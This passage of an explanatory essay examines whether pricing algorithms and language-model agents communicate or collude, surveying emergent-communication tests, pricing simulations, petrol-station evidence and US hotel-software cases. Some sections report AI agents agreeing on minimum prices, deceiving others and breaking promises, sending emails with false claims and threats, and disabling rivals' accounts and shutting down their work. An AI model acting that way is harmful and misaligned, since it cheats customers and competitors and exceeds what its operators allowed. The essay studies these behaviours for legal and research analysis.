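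Evidence about goals has a similar limit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared an agent's route across a grid with the best possible route. The agent's performance varied with the task's difficulty, but changed little when the task was altered in ways that kept the difficulty the same. This suggests the agent was pursuing its target and not just repeating familiar moves. But the researchers had chosen the target, and the agent could reach it without anyone recognising what it was trying to do.

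Looking inside the agent could help separate plans from beliefs. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses whether models have internal representations that direct their actions and play a part in planning, as intentions do. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn that methods for looking inside models are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. If part of a model became active whenever the model wrote "I'll hold my price", we would still need to know whether that activity affected the price the model set.

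### Pricing agents that only use a table

Few people would say that a Q-learning agent has intentions. The rival's responses affect the profit estimates in the agent's table, but nothing in the table represents what the rival believes or will recognise. By Green and Michel's standard, the agent, like the vacuum cleaner, has at most a goal.

Dennett's view may seem more generous, but predicting an agent's behavior by assuming that it wants profit can fail. The agents in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiments missed a profitable departure from the high price. Anyone who had assumed that they were rational and understood their market would have predicted that they would take it. We could say instead that each agent wrongly believed the departure would be unprofitable, but we would have to look in the table to know that. Once training is over, it is simpler to predict that the agent will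 charge the price with the highest entry in the current row.

If the agents in Scenes A and B are of this kind, they don't mean anything by their prices and share no intention to keep them high. The night-time price move in Scene B could still be a signal on Skyrms's account or the selection account, since neither requires intentions. A seller who notices the move and leaves the program running may intend something the program doesn't.

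### If intention comes in degrees

In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, predictions based on belief became more accurate as the models became more capable, and the models didn't divide neatly into those with beliefs and those without. The same might be true of intention. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) treats whether chatbots can assert things as a hard case, with serious arguments on both sides.

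Green and Michel don't think assertions or promises can come in degrees. Someone either has or hasn't made a bet, and it is hard to see what making part of one would involve. But a yes-or-no category can depend on something gradual. People mature gradually, yet they legally become adults on a particular birthday. Intention could come in degrees even if promises don't, provided we can say how much intention a promise requires.

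One relevant measure is how firmly an agent sticks to a plan. Stone and Stojnić note that, on a common philosophical view, forming an intention means no longer treating every option as open. They doubt that systems trained to maximise a reward commit themselves in this way. To study this, researchers could wait until an agent has promised to hold its price, then give it increasingly profitable chances to undercut. It might turn down a gain of 1 but take a gain of 7. If an otherwise identical agent that had promised nothing did the same, the promise would have added no commitment.

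How much commitment is enough may depend on why we are asking. A researcher who studies how agents influence each other can report how strong a commitment is without setting a threshold, but a court that has to decide whether there was a conspiracy must set one. Requiring strong proof wouldn't solve this problem, because a court could know exactly how an agent behaves and still have to decide whether a weak commitment counts.

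## How to test whether one agent's behaviour carries a message to another

On accounts of communication that don't require intentions, observing and experimenting on agents may be enough to show that they communicate. Most of the methods come from emergent communication, a field in which researchers train agents together and study the signals that develop.

### Agents that develop their own signals

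In a typical experiment, researchers give agents a channel for sending symbols that mean nothing at first, and reward the agents for succeeding at a task. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used a game much like Lewis's signalling game. Two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, saw a pair of images, and the receiver had to rely on the sender's message to pick the right one. The networks developed a code that worked. The researchers could also bring the symbols closer to categories people would recognise by changing the game.

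In a better-known experiment, Facebook researchers trained bots on English negotiations between people and had them bargain over how to divide some items. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) reports that the bots negotiated much better when the researchers trained them to achieve their goals as well as to imitate people. But the bots earned no points for keeping to English, according to eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, and they drifted away from it.

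Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) explains that the researchers only reprogrammed the bots, although headlines implied that Facebook had shut the bots down because they were getting out of control. Bots had invented codes before. The Independent quotes Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, on the reason for the change: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

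The bots' strange text doesn't show that they had invented a language, though much of the coverage also assumed they had. A bot might repeat a word because the other bot responds to it, or only because nothing in its training discourages repetition.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide the question into two parts:

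- **Positive signalling:** an agent's messages depend on what it observes or what it is going to do.
- **Positive listening:** another agent acts differently because of those messages.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative messages even when no other agent uses them. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which the agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action. Both agents could see the payoffs, which changed at random every round. The messages came to predict the sender's next action. On a measure of how much a message reduces uncertainty about that action, agents with two actions to choose from scored 0.202, while random messages scored almost zero. Someone reading the messages might well have concluded that the agents were telling each other their plans.

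The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. These agents could learn nothing from each other's messages, yet the messages they sent predicted their actions about as well as before, with a score of 0.198. This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. During training, those layers came to sort situations by the best action, so the message varied with the action as a by-product. When the researchers used separate networks for the two choices, the score fell to 0.028.

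The receivers had little reason to use the messages, because they could already learn about as much from the payoffs. In 89% of the two-action test games, changing the message made almost no difference to what the receiver chose. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, even the signalling disappeared, since the agents could adapt to each other's actions. Sellers in a stable market may have little use for a code for the same reason.

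A correlation between one agent's message and the *other* agent's action is not enough either, because both may depend on something else. The correlation can also be missing even when the receiver uses every message. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change at random from game to game, the best reply to the same announcement will be one action in half the games and the other action in the rest, so the announcements and replies will look unrelated when averaged over many games.

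Researchers also disagree about what listening requires. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening if it actively processes a message, even if it then disregards the message. In Scene C, where the agents exchange emails, an agent that reads an offer and rejects it would count as listening even if its price never changed. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "listening", but behaviour alone may not show whether an agent meets it.

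### Changing the message and nothing else

Cutting off the channel to see whether the agents do worse is an obvious experiment, but a limited one. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), another survey, warns that a drop in performance is weak evidence of communication, because the channel's extra capacity may have helped the agents learn without carrying any messages. Neural networks can also fail on unfamiliar input, and a blank message may be unfamiliar. It is safer to substitute a message that the receiver might really have received.

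The test has four steps:

1. Put the receiver in a particular situation, and fix everything it can observe.
2. Give it a message and record how likely it is to choose each action.
3. Put it back in the same situation, change only the message, and record its choices again. Do this for every possible message.
4. Measure how much the choices differ, then repeat the test in other situations and take the average.

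Lowe and colleagues call the result the causal influence of communication. Because the test compares choices within a single situation, it also detects influence on a listener whose best reply changes from one situation to the next.

In Scene B, an investigator can apply the same idea to the brief price moves that one agent makes at night, since there are no separate messages to replace. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this with ordinary actions. It replaces what one agent did with something else it could have done, and calculates how the other agent's next choice would change.

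### A test of the night-time price move

Suppose an investigator has records for 200 nights. The leader's price moved briefly on 100 of them, and the rival raised its own price the next morning after 80 of those nights. It did so after only 20 of the other 100. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Signal.** The leader learned to make the move because the rival responds to it.
- **Cue.** The leader's price jumps whenever its system loads a higher price for the next day, and the rival has learned to take advantage of this.
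- **Common cause.** Wholesale costs rose on the nights in question. A cost increase makes the leader's program recalculate, which briefly disturbs its price. It also makes the rival more likely to raise its price, whether or not the leader's price moves.

The investigator runs copies of both programs in a simulated market with the same pattern of costs. Each night, a coin toss instead of the leader's program determines whether the leader's price moves. The investigator records the rival's first price of the morning, which it sets before it can see the leader's. The rival's copy must not keep learning during the test, because the random moves predict nothing and it would soon learn to ignore them.

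If costs explain the pattern, they will now rise on about half the nights with a move and half the nights without one. The rival will raise its price with the same probability in both groups:

1/2 × 80% + 1/2 × 20% = 50%.

If the rival is responding to the move itself, the original gap will remain. With 100 nights in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20.

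This doesn't distinguish a signal from a cue, because the rival responds to the move in both cases. To tell them apart, the investigator has to find out why the leader makes the move. One way is to retrain the leader with a rival that can't see night-time prices. If the move exists because of the rival's response, it should rarely appear. The retraining should start from a version of the leader that hasn't yet learned the move. The move costs almost nothing, so a leader that has already learned it might keep making it long after it stops working.

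The table shows the results we would expect.

| Explanation | Rival raises its price, in the original records (after a move / after none) | Rival raises its price, with moves inserted at random (after a move / after none) | Leader's moves per 100 nights, after retraining with a rival that can't see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | Close to 0 |
| Cue | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | About 50 |
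| Common cause | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | About 50 |

The original records are the same in every row, so no analysis of those two percentages could show which explanation is correct. In practice, the rival may respond partly to costs and partly to the move, in which case inserting moves at random will shrink the gap without closing it.

The 2020 survey treats high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for communication. This is reasonable when agents have a channel used only for messages. But prices have other uses, so a price can influence another agent without carrying a message. A person's breath likewise influences a mosquito that follows it, though the person isn't communicating with the mosquito.

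Like Sethi's simulation test for collusion, these experiments require working copies of the programs. Without copies, the investigator could look for nights when something unrelated to costs or pricing plans, such as a server failure, moved the leader's price. If the rival still raised its price on the following mornings, a common cause would be a less likely explanation.

### Tests on language-model agents

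Agents built on language models can act alike without signals, because they often share a model or learned from similar text. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often matched or outperformed people at coordinating without communication, by choosing options that stand out. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of the same model tended to choose the same action, which helped them when they needed to match but hurt them when they needed to differ. A shared model is a common cause, like the wholesale costs, but it is present in every round, so an investigator can't compare rounds with and without it.

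Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination in groups of ten agents that couldn't exchange messages. The agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl measured how much of what happened next could be predicted from the agents' guesses together but not from any single agent's guesses. To rule out coincidence, Riedl shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's pattern but broke the alignment between agents. This method can detect coordination, but Riedl doesn't claim that it shows which agent influenced which.

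Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested for influence directly. They gave four agents an arithmetic task each and one shared place to store notes, which the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace. Two of the agents needed each other's intermediate results. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both of these agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. When the researchers made the notes private without changing the instructions, the number fell to zero in both versions, so the agents had clearly been using each other's notes.

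It is less clear whether the two agents wrote the notes for each other. They wrote notes in all 50 runs, whether or not anyone else could read them. Abrahamsson and colleagues take this as evidence against intentional signalling, but the evidence is weak because the agents couldn't tell whether their notes were private. An agent trying to signal would have written just as often in both conditions. The researchers acknowledge that settling the question would take an experiment that varies what writers know about their readers.

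Just counting how often agents read each other's notes can be misleading. In one set of runs with a smaller model, there were 76 cases of an agent reading a value that another had written. In 61 of these, the agent was looking for its own note, which another agent had overwritten by using the same label.

Other researchers have replaced the messages themselves. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied four small models in repeated games. When the agents could send each other a sentence before each move, they switched actions in 19% of rounds instead of 64%. To find out why, the researchers replayed individual decisions with the same history but a different message. In one model, Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message, while irrelevant text reduced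 it by 7 points. In another, Falcon, irrelevant text worked about as well as the partner's message. Comparing games with and without messages would not have revealed this difference.

Messages can also have effects that cancel out. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied systems in which one model passes its internal numerical state to another instead of writing text. They replaced the message about a problem with one the sender had produced for a different problem. On one set of maths problems, the real messages lowered a small model's accuracy by 1 point, while messages about the wrong problem lowered it by about 6. The right content therefore improved accuracy by about 5 points, even though the overall effect of the messages was slightly negative. On a harder set, the real messages raised accuracy by 15 points, but more than half of this gain remained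 when the messages were about the wrong problem.

### Influence without commitment

A message can also influence a receiver while carrying almost no true information. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or exploit the other. Messages from agents with neutral or benevolent instructions carried about 0.5 bits of information about the sender's next action, out of a possible 1. Messages from agents told to deceive carried 0.02 bits, and these agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Yet in a related four-player game, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round when the agents could talk and 3.76 when they couldn't.

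This is roughly the reverse of what Lowe and colleagues found, since the deceptive messages seem to have changed what others did without revealing what the sender would do. It also shows why measuring information is a poor way to test for agreement, since on Gilbert's account a promise can bind the person who makes it even if it doesn't help anyone predict what they will do.

Strong influence doesn't establish a commitment either. Suppose the tests confirm that the night-time move in Scene B is a signal, and that it increases from 20% to 80% the chance that the rival will raise its price. The move might mean "I'll raise my price if you will", or only "I'm about to raise my price". The rival could respond the same way to both, but only the first proposes a bargain. A court might count the result as a plus factor, but would still have to decide whether the sellers had agreed to anything.

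Even when agents communicate in words, their announcements may not match their actions. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents wrote a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. GPT-5.2 departed from its announcements 97% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15% of the time in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort any agent made. In that second game, Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it had announced. When the researchers mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, and the resulting gaps in payoffs lasted for all ten rounds.

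Experiments like this can show how each model treats an announcement, but not which model is right about what the announcement committed the sender to. Under contract law's objective test, the commitment could be the same for a model that always does what it announces and one that never does.

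## What pricing experiments show about coordination with and without messages

Cartel law focuses on communication partly because rivals seem to need it to coordinate. Ezrachi and Stucke (2020), in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, report that several economists thought three or more rivals were unlikely to coordinate without communicating, whether people or algorithms set their prices. If so, existing law is enough, because it already covers the communication they would need. Ezrachi and Stucke reply that courts in Europe and the US have seen rivals keep prices high for long periods without any sign of contact. Experiments can test the economists' claim more directly, because researchers control what the agents can send each other.

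### Q-learning agents that see only prices

The best-known experiment is a version of Scene A. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market, with no way to exchange messages. In the two-seller version, each unit costs a seller 1 to supply, and the share of potential customers who buy from the first seller is

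e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. A seller that raises its price therefore loses some customers, but never all of them.

With 100 potential customers, two sellers that compete will each charge about 1.47 and earn 22.3 per period. If they set prices to maximise their joint profit, each will charge about 1.93 and earn 33.7. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the agents got from the first outcome towards the second:

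profit gain = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (profit at the joint maximum − competitive profit).

The gain was about 85%, or a profit of about 32 per period in this example. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when the researchers changed the number of sellers, gave them different costs or made the market less predictable.

To find out what was keeping prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single period after the agents had finished learning. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

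Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern when they repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of agents. On average, the rival's price fell from 1.78 to about the competitive level, and in 98% of pairs the old prices returned, typically within about five periods. But when they forced one agent to raise its price to the joint maximum, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it had after the price cut. Epivent and Lambin had already noticed this in the same simulated market.

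A rule could in theory punish every departure from the usual price, upwards or downwards, though nobody has documented a human cartel that used one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a simpler explanation. In about nine pairs out of ten, the agents end up at the same prices, or in the same cycle of prices, from any starting point, so their prices would return there after any disturbance. This makes it hard to interpret the rival's price cut as a warning against undercutting.

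The experiment shows that agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. But what each agent learns depends heavily on its partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents that had trained separately, without letting them learn further, prices fell most of the way back to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues had seen the profit gain drop from 85% to about 20% after a similar swap, though their agents kept learning and partly recovered.

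The agents depend on the partners they trained with, much like players in the signalling game, who may not understand a stranger who learned the opposite code. But agents can depend on their partners without having a code. Eschenbaum and colleagues think each agent has simply adapted too closely to the one opponent it trained with.

### Slow learning and artificial markets

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair of agents for two million periods. A shop that changed its price every minute would need almost four years to do the same, and one that changed it daily would need about 5,500 years. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) concludes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a real market. One reason, Frick points out, is that both agents try prices at random at first. An agent can't learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because that rival won't punish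 a price cut.

A firm could avoid the wait by training its agent in a simulation before using it. But its rival's agent would probably have trained separately, and agents that trained separately coordinate poorly when paired. The agents that Calvano and colleagues re-paired needed tens of thousands more periods to recover, and in a real market their owners would lose money in the meantime.

Faster algorithms weaken the objection. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the early research, describes an experiment with a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. These agents learned to collude sooner, though they earned somewhat less in the end. When one faced an ordinary Q-learning agent, it exploited the slower learner instead of colluding. Frick found that some more advanced algorithms can reach high prices much faster than the agents Calvano and colleagues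 used, but only in some runs.

Firms may not need their agents to learn how to coordinate. The Q-learning agent in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* settled on a rule that rewards cooperation and punishes a departure for one period, and a programmer could write that rule directly. The same paper cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software say their algorithms learn on their own.

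The other common objection is that the results depend on details of the simulation. A standard Q-learning agent learns only what it earned at the price it charged. When Asker and colleagues let short-sighted agents also learn what they would have earned at every other price, prices fell to the competitive level. The high prices in Scene A may therefore partly result from agents lacking this information. Every price in these simulated markets also affects sales, with no equivalent of three in the morning, so we can learn little from the experiments about whether agents would develop the nearly free signal in Scene B.

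### High prices without a threat

The result by Collina and her colleagues is harder to explain by rewards and punishments, because one of the two sellers never reacts to the other. Quanta Magazine explains it in terms of regret. If your opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock more than half the time, you will regret not having played paper in every round. Some learning algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, a player has no regrets of this kind. A stricter type also guarantees that the player couldn't have done better by replacing every instance of one move with another, such as playing paper every time it played scissors. When both sellers use the stricter type, prices end up competitive.

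A simplified example shows how a seller that ignores its rival can change this. Two shops with no costs sell the same product, priced in whole euros. Each day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop if its price is €10 or less, and they split evenly between the shops if the prices are equal. If the shops keep undercutting each other, the price falls to €1 and each earns €50 a day.

Now suppose one shop tosses a coin every morning and charges €10 for heads and €5 for tails. The other uses a learning algorithm. If the algorithm charges €9, it gets all the customers half the time and earns €450 a day on average. If it charges €4, it gets all the customers every day but earns only €400. No other price earns more than €400, so the algorithm learns to charge €9. On average, customers now pay €7 and the shop with the coin earns €250 a day.

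The random strategy that Collina and Arunachaleswaran found puts a high probability on very high prices and spreads the rest over a wide range of lower ones, which leaves the two sellers with nearly equal profits. The exact probabilities don't matter much, since many other choices also lead to high prices.

This is a problem for any test that looks for punishment. If an investigator forces the algorithm to charge €4 for a day, the other shop will toss its coin the next morning as usual. If the investigator forces the coin-tossing shop to cut its price for a day, the algorithm will hardly respond, because it goes by what has worked over a long period. The investigator will find no retaliation, even though customers are paying seven times the competitive price.

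Looking for unreasonable software may not help either. The learning shop uses the kind of algorithm that leads to competitive prices when both sellers adopt it. Hartline would therefore ban every other kind, and he and his colleagues can check compliance without reading a program's code. Under that rule, the shop with the coin would be at fault. But Roth, who worked with Collina, points out that a seller may choose a fixed strategy just by being "kind of dumb", and that this hasn't been illegal in the past.

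The coin-tossing shop sells nothing on days when it charges €10, so it benefits from that price only through the effect on its rival. The high price leaves the rival with more customers, and this works even if the rival doesn't treat the price as a signal. The case resembles Scene A, except that only one seller learns. It shows that prices can rise without messages and even without each seller responding to the other.

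### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is much scarcer. The best-known study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), in which Assad, Clark and colleagues examined German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they identified likely users by abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices.

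In a 2020 working-paper version, they estimated that adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its wholesale cost, by 9% on average. The increase appeared only at stations with local competitors. Where there were just two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely become better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Frick notes that the effect took a couple of years to develop, about as long as people took to coordinate prices in another study. We would expect this delay if the programs, or the people using them, were gradually learning to coordinate.

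The stations probably belong in Scene A, but the researchers observed the prices, not the programs that set them. They couldn't rule out that the owners had talked, that the programs had found a signal like the one in Scene B, or that both stations had bought the same software. So the study is better evidence that pricing software can raise prices in a real market than that it can do so without communication.

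### Language-model agents that see only prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, an agent read its costs, the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

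All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and none mentioned colluding or punishing a rival. Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed in a few lines. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive options and to remember that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

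Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times with GPT-4. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first version led to much higher prices, sometimes higher than a single owner of both firms would have charged, and to total profits close to the highest possible. The second version seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. It didn't tell them anything new, because agents given the first version also knew, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more.

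The agents' notes may help explain why prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 5% of the mark-up that a single owner would charge. A sentence about undercutting lowered the next price by about the same amount, so removing the original notes can't explain both results.

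The written plans affected what the agents did, which is some evidence that such agents have objectives. But an agent can want to avoid a price war without trying to tell its rival so, and then its price has no speaker meaning.

The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. With the first version of the instructions, an agent whose rival had lowered its price by 10 cents tended to charge about 1 cent less in the next period. With the second, the cut was about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, and the agents' reactions persisted for several periods. But responses this small don't show that undercutting would have been unprofitable.

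This is Scene A with a different kind of agent. The agents reached high prices within 300 periods, which largely answers the objection about slow learning. Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 and for firms that use different kinds of pricing agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by contrast, found that collusion weakens when agents differ in the ways real ones typically do.

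The agents exchanged no messages, but unlike untrained Q-learning agents, these language models had already learned from human writing, which includes a good deal about price wars and how to avoid them. Fish and colleagues suggest that even published research and court cases on price-fixing might encourage models to price this way. Two agents could then coordinate because they started with similar expectations about how rivals behave.

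### Adding a private channel

Anthropic ran a pricing game with and without a private channel for messages between the agents. Each game had three to eight agents, all with a wholesale cost of 10 and each trying to maximise its own profit. With the channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, as in Scene C but with more sellers.

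Anthropic then removed every direct channel, so the experiment matched Scene A. It reports that the agents still colluded by using a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. If so, groups larger than two can coordinate without messages, which the economists Ezrachi and Stucke describe thought unlikely.

However, identical prices are not enough to show this. Sellers with the same costs and product will also charge identical prices if they compete fiercely, and those prices will be close to 10. Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the agents' prices were. Matching prices could also partly reflect the fact that copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 out of 30 agents that were starting to build a game gave their branch of the code the same name.

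Being able to talk doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate either. Anthropic's agents could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. They still all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

Anthropic also saw agents sabotage each other in a separate experiment that didn't involve prices. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first didn't know about one another. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable each other's accounts and shut down each other's work. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left notes that explained their conflicting instructions and arranged a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Communication helped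 here because the agents had misunderstood each other's goals, whereas rival sellers can usually guess that the others want higher profits.

### A year of emails between competitors

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what such agents write to each other. It uses Andon Labs' year-long vending-machine simulation, typically with four agents that share customers and each start with $500. The agents can email each other privately, see each other's prices and stock, and trade goods and money. The researchers instruct them to run a profitable business, and neither encourage nor forbid collusion.

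Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. A language model classified each email using written rules. The most important rule separates buying from selling. Agents may combine their orders to get a discount from a large supplier, but coordinating what they charge customers counts as collusion. The table gives examples adapted from those in the rules.

| What the email says | Classification | Reason |
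|---|---|---|
| "Let's both charge $3.49 for Coke" | Explicit collusion | It proposes specific terms for sales to customers |
| "I'm going to raise my Coke price to $2.50 next week" | Tacit collusion | A reasonable competitor might take it as an invitation to follow |
| "My costs have gone up 15%" | Neutral | It gives information without announcing a price |
| "Let's combine our orders to get a discount" | Neutral | It concerns buying, not selling |
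| "I won't agree to a minimum price, because that's collusion" | Pro-competitive | It recognises the proposal as anticompetitive and refuses for that reason |

Li and colleagues use "tacit collusion" for a message that hints at coordination, whereas economists use the term for collusion that requires no messages. Li and colleagues never count an agent's price changes alone as collusion. Their test for a hint resembles the objective test in contract law, since it depends on how a reasonable competitor would respond.

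The classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that covers false claims, manipulation and threats as well as collusion. About 65% of these made false factual claims. Explicit and tacit collusion together accounted for about 21%, or roughly 70 emails, between 2% and 3% of all the emails. Li and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two. Explicit proposals to collude made up an unusually large share of the misaligned emails from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1.

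These figures are approximate, and the true rate may be higher. One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand and considered seven of them misaligned. The classifier caught four of those seven and wrongly flagged one of the others. Models from two other companies had similar overall rates, 11.5% and 10.4%.

The emails belong in Scene C, but an email can be collusive without being an agreement, because an offer counts as explicit collusion even if nobody answers it. In one example, an agent wrote that it and two others had been discussing prices, and asked a fourth to join them in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The email is clearly a proposal, but it doesn't show whether the fourth agent accepted, or even whether the first three had agreed on anything.

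Some evidence suggests that the agents meant what they wrote. The researchers had summaries of the agents' reasoning from before they sent 218 of the misaligned emails. In 33 cases the summary explicitly confirmed a misaligned intention, and most of these involved collusion. For example, the agent that proposed the $2.50 price had written that it should contact its competitor about coordinating prices. Summaries can leave out much of a model's reasoning, so 33 is probably too low.

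Agents kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31% of those in neutral emails. This is some evidence that the misaligned emails were not all empty talk. But the promises were about transfers, not prices, and a seller that kept them might still undercut the price it had proposed.

Li and colleagues studied what agents wrote, but didn't test whether their emails raised prices. The agents could see each other's prices throughout, so they might have coordinated without writing to each other. To measure the emails' effect, researchers would have to run the same market with the same models and no email, then compare the prices that customers paid.

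## Competitors that use the same pricing software

In these pricing experiments, each agent worked for one seller, even when the agents ran on the same model. In Scene D, two sellers get their prices from the same supplier's program and may never contact each other. US courts have begun to decide when such sellers have agreed on prices, and the leading cases concern casino hotels.

### Why a wheel needs a rim

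A hub-and-spoke conspiracy, like the one in *Interstate Circuit*, needs a common partner and a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves. Suppose every bakery in a town buys its flour from the same mill. Each bakery has an agreement with the mill, but the bakeries still compete with each other. Now suppose each baker tells the mill that he will raise the price of bread if the others do, and the mill passes this on. The bakers now have an agreement with each other, although they have never spoken to each other.

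The rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, affects what a plaintiff has to prove. US courts treat price-fixing among competitors as illegal in itself, so a plaintiff doesn't need to show that it did harm. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. When competitors license the same software, their contracts with the supplier are easy to prove, so the dispute is usually about whether the competitors agreed with each other.

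### The Las Vegas hotels

Both leading cases concern Rainmaker, a set of programs that the software company Cendyn licenses to hotels. A hotel continuously supplies data on its prices and bookings, and the software recommends what to charge for each room. Cendyn has advertised that hotels accept 90% of the recommendations.

Guests who stayed on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn and several hotel companies. They claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. A trial judge found too few facts to support this, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. Their remaining claim was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices.

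The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for much of the western US, rejected the second claim in August 2025. Judge Carlos Bea explained in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) that a licence obliges Cendyn to provide software and the hotel to pay for it, but doesn't restrict how the hotel competes for guests. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If the firm discovers that gamblers like to sleep late, several hotels might buy the same research and start charging extra for a late check-out. Guests might pay more, but each hotel would still want to win guests from the others.

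The comparison depends on what the software does with confidential data. The guests hadn't alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. Bea noted that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared such data among the hotels. He also didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control over its prices.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026. This left the ruling in place but didn't endorse its reasoning.

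### The Atlantic City hotels

Guests at casino hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, brought a similar suit. A trial judge dismissed it, finding it much like the Las Vegas case. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, revived it in July 2026 in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* The table compares what the two groups of guests argued and alleged.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
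|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other to follow the software |
| Confidential data | Each hotel gave Cendyn its own data, but the guests didn't allege that Cendyn used it to advise other hotels | Cendyn combined all the hotels' data to advise each of them |
| Rejecting a recommendation | Staff needed override permissions, but a hotel didn't have to accept the price | Hotels were to override only in "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored them on how often they did |
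| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
| Result | The hotels won | The case continues |

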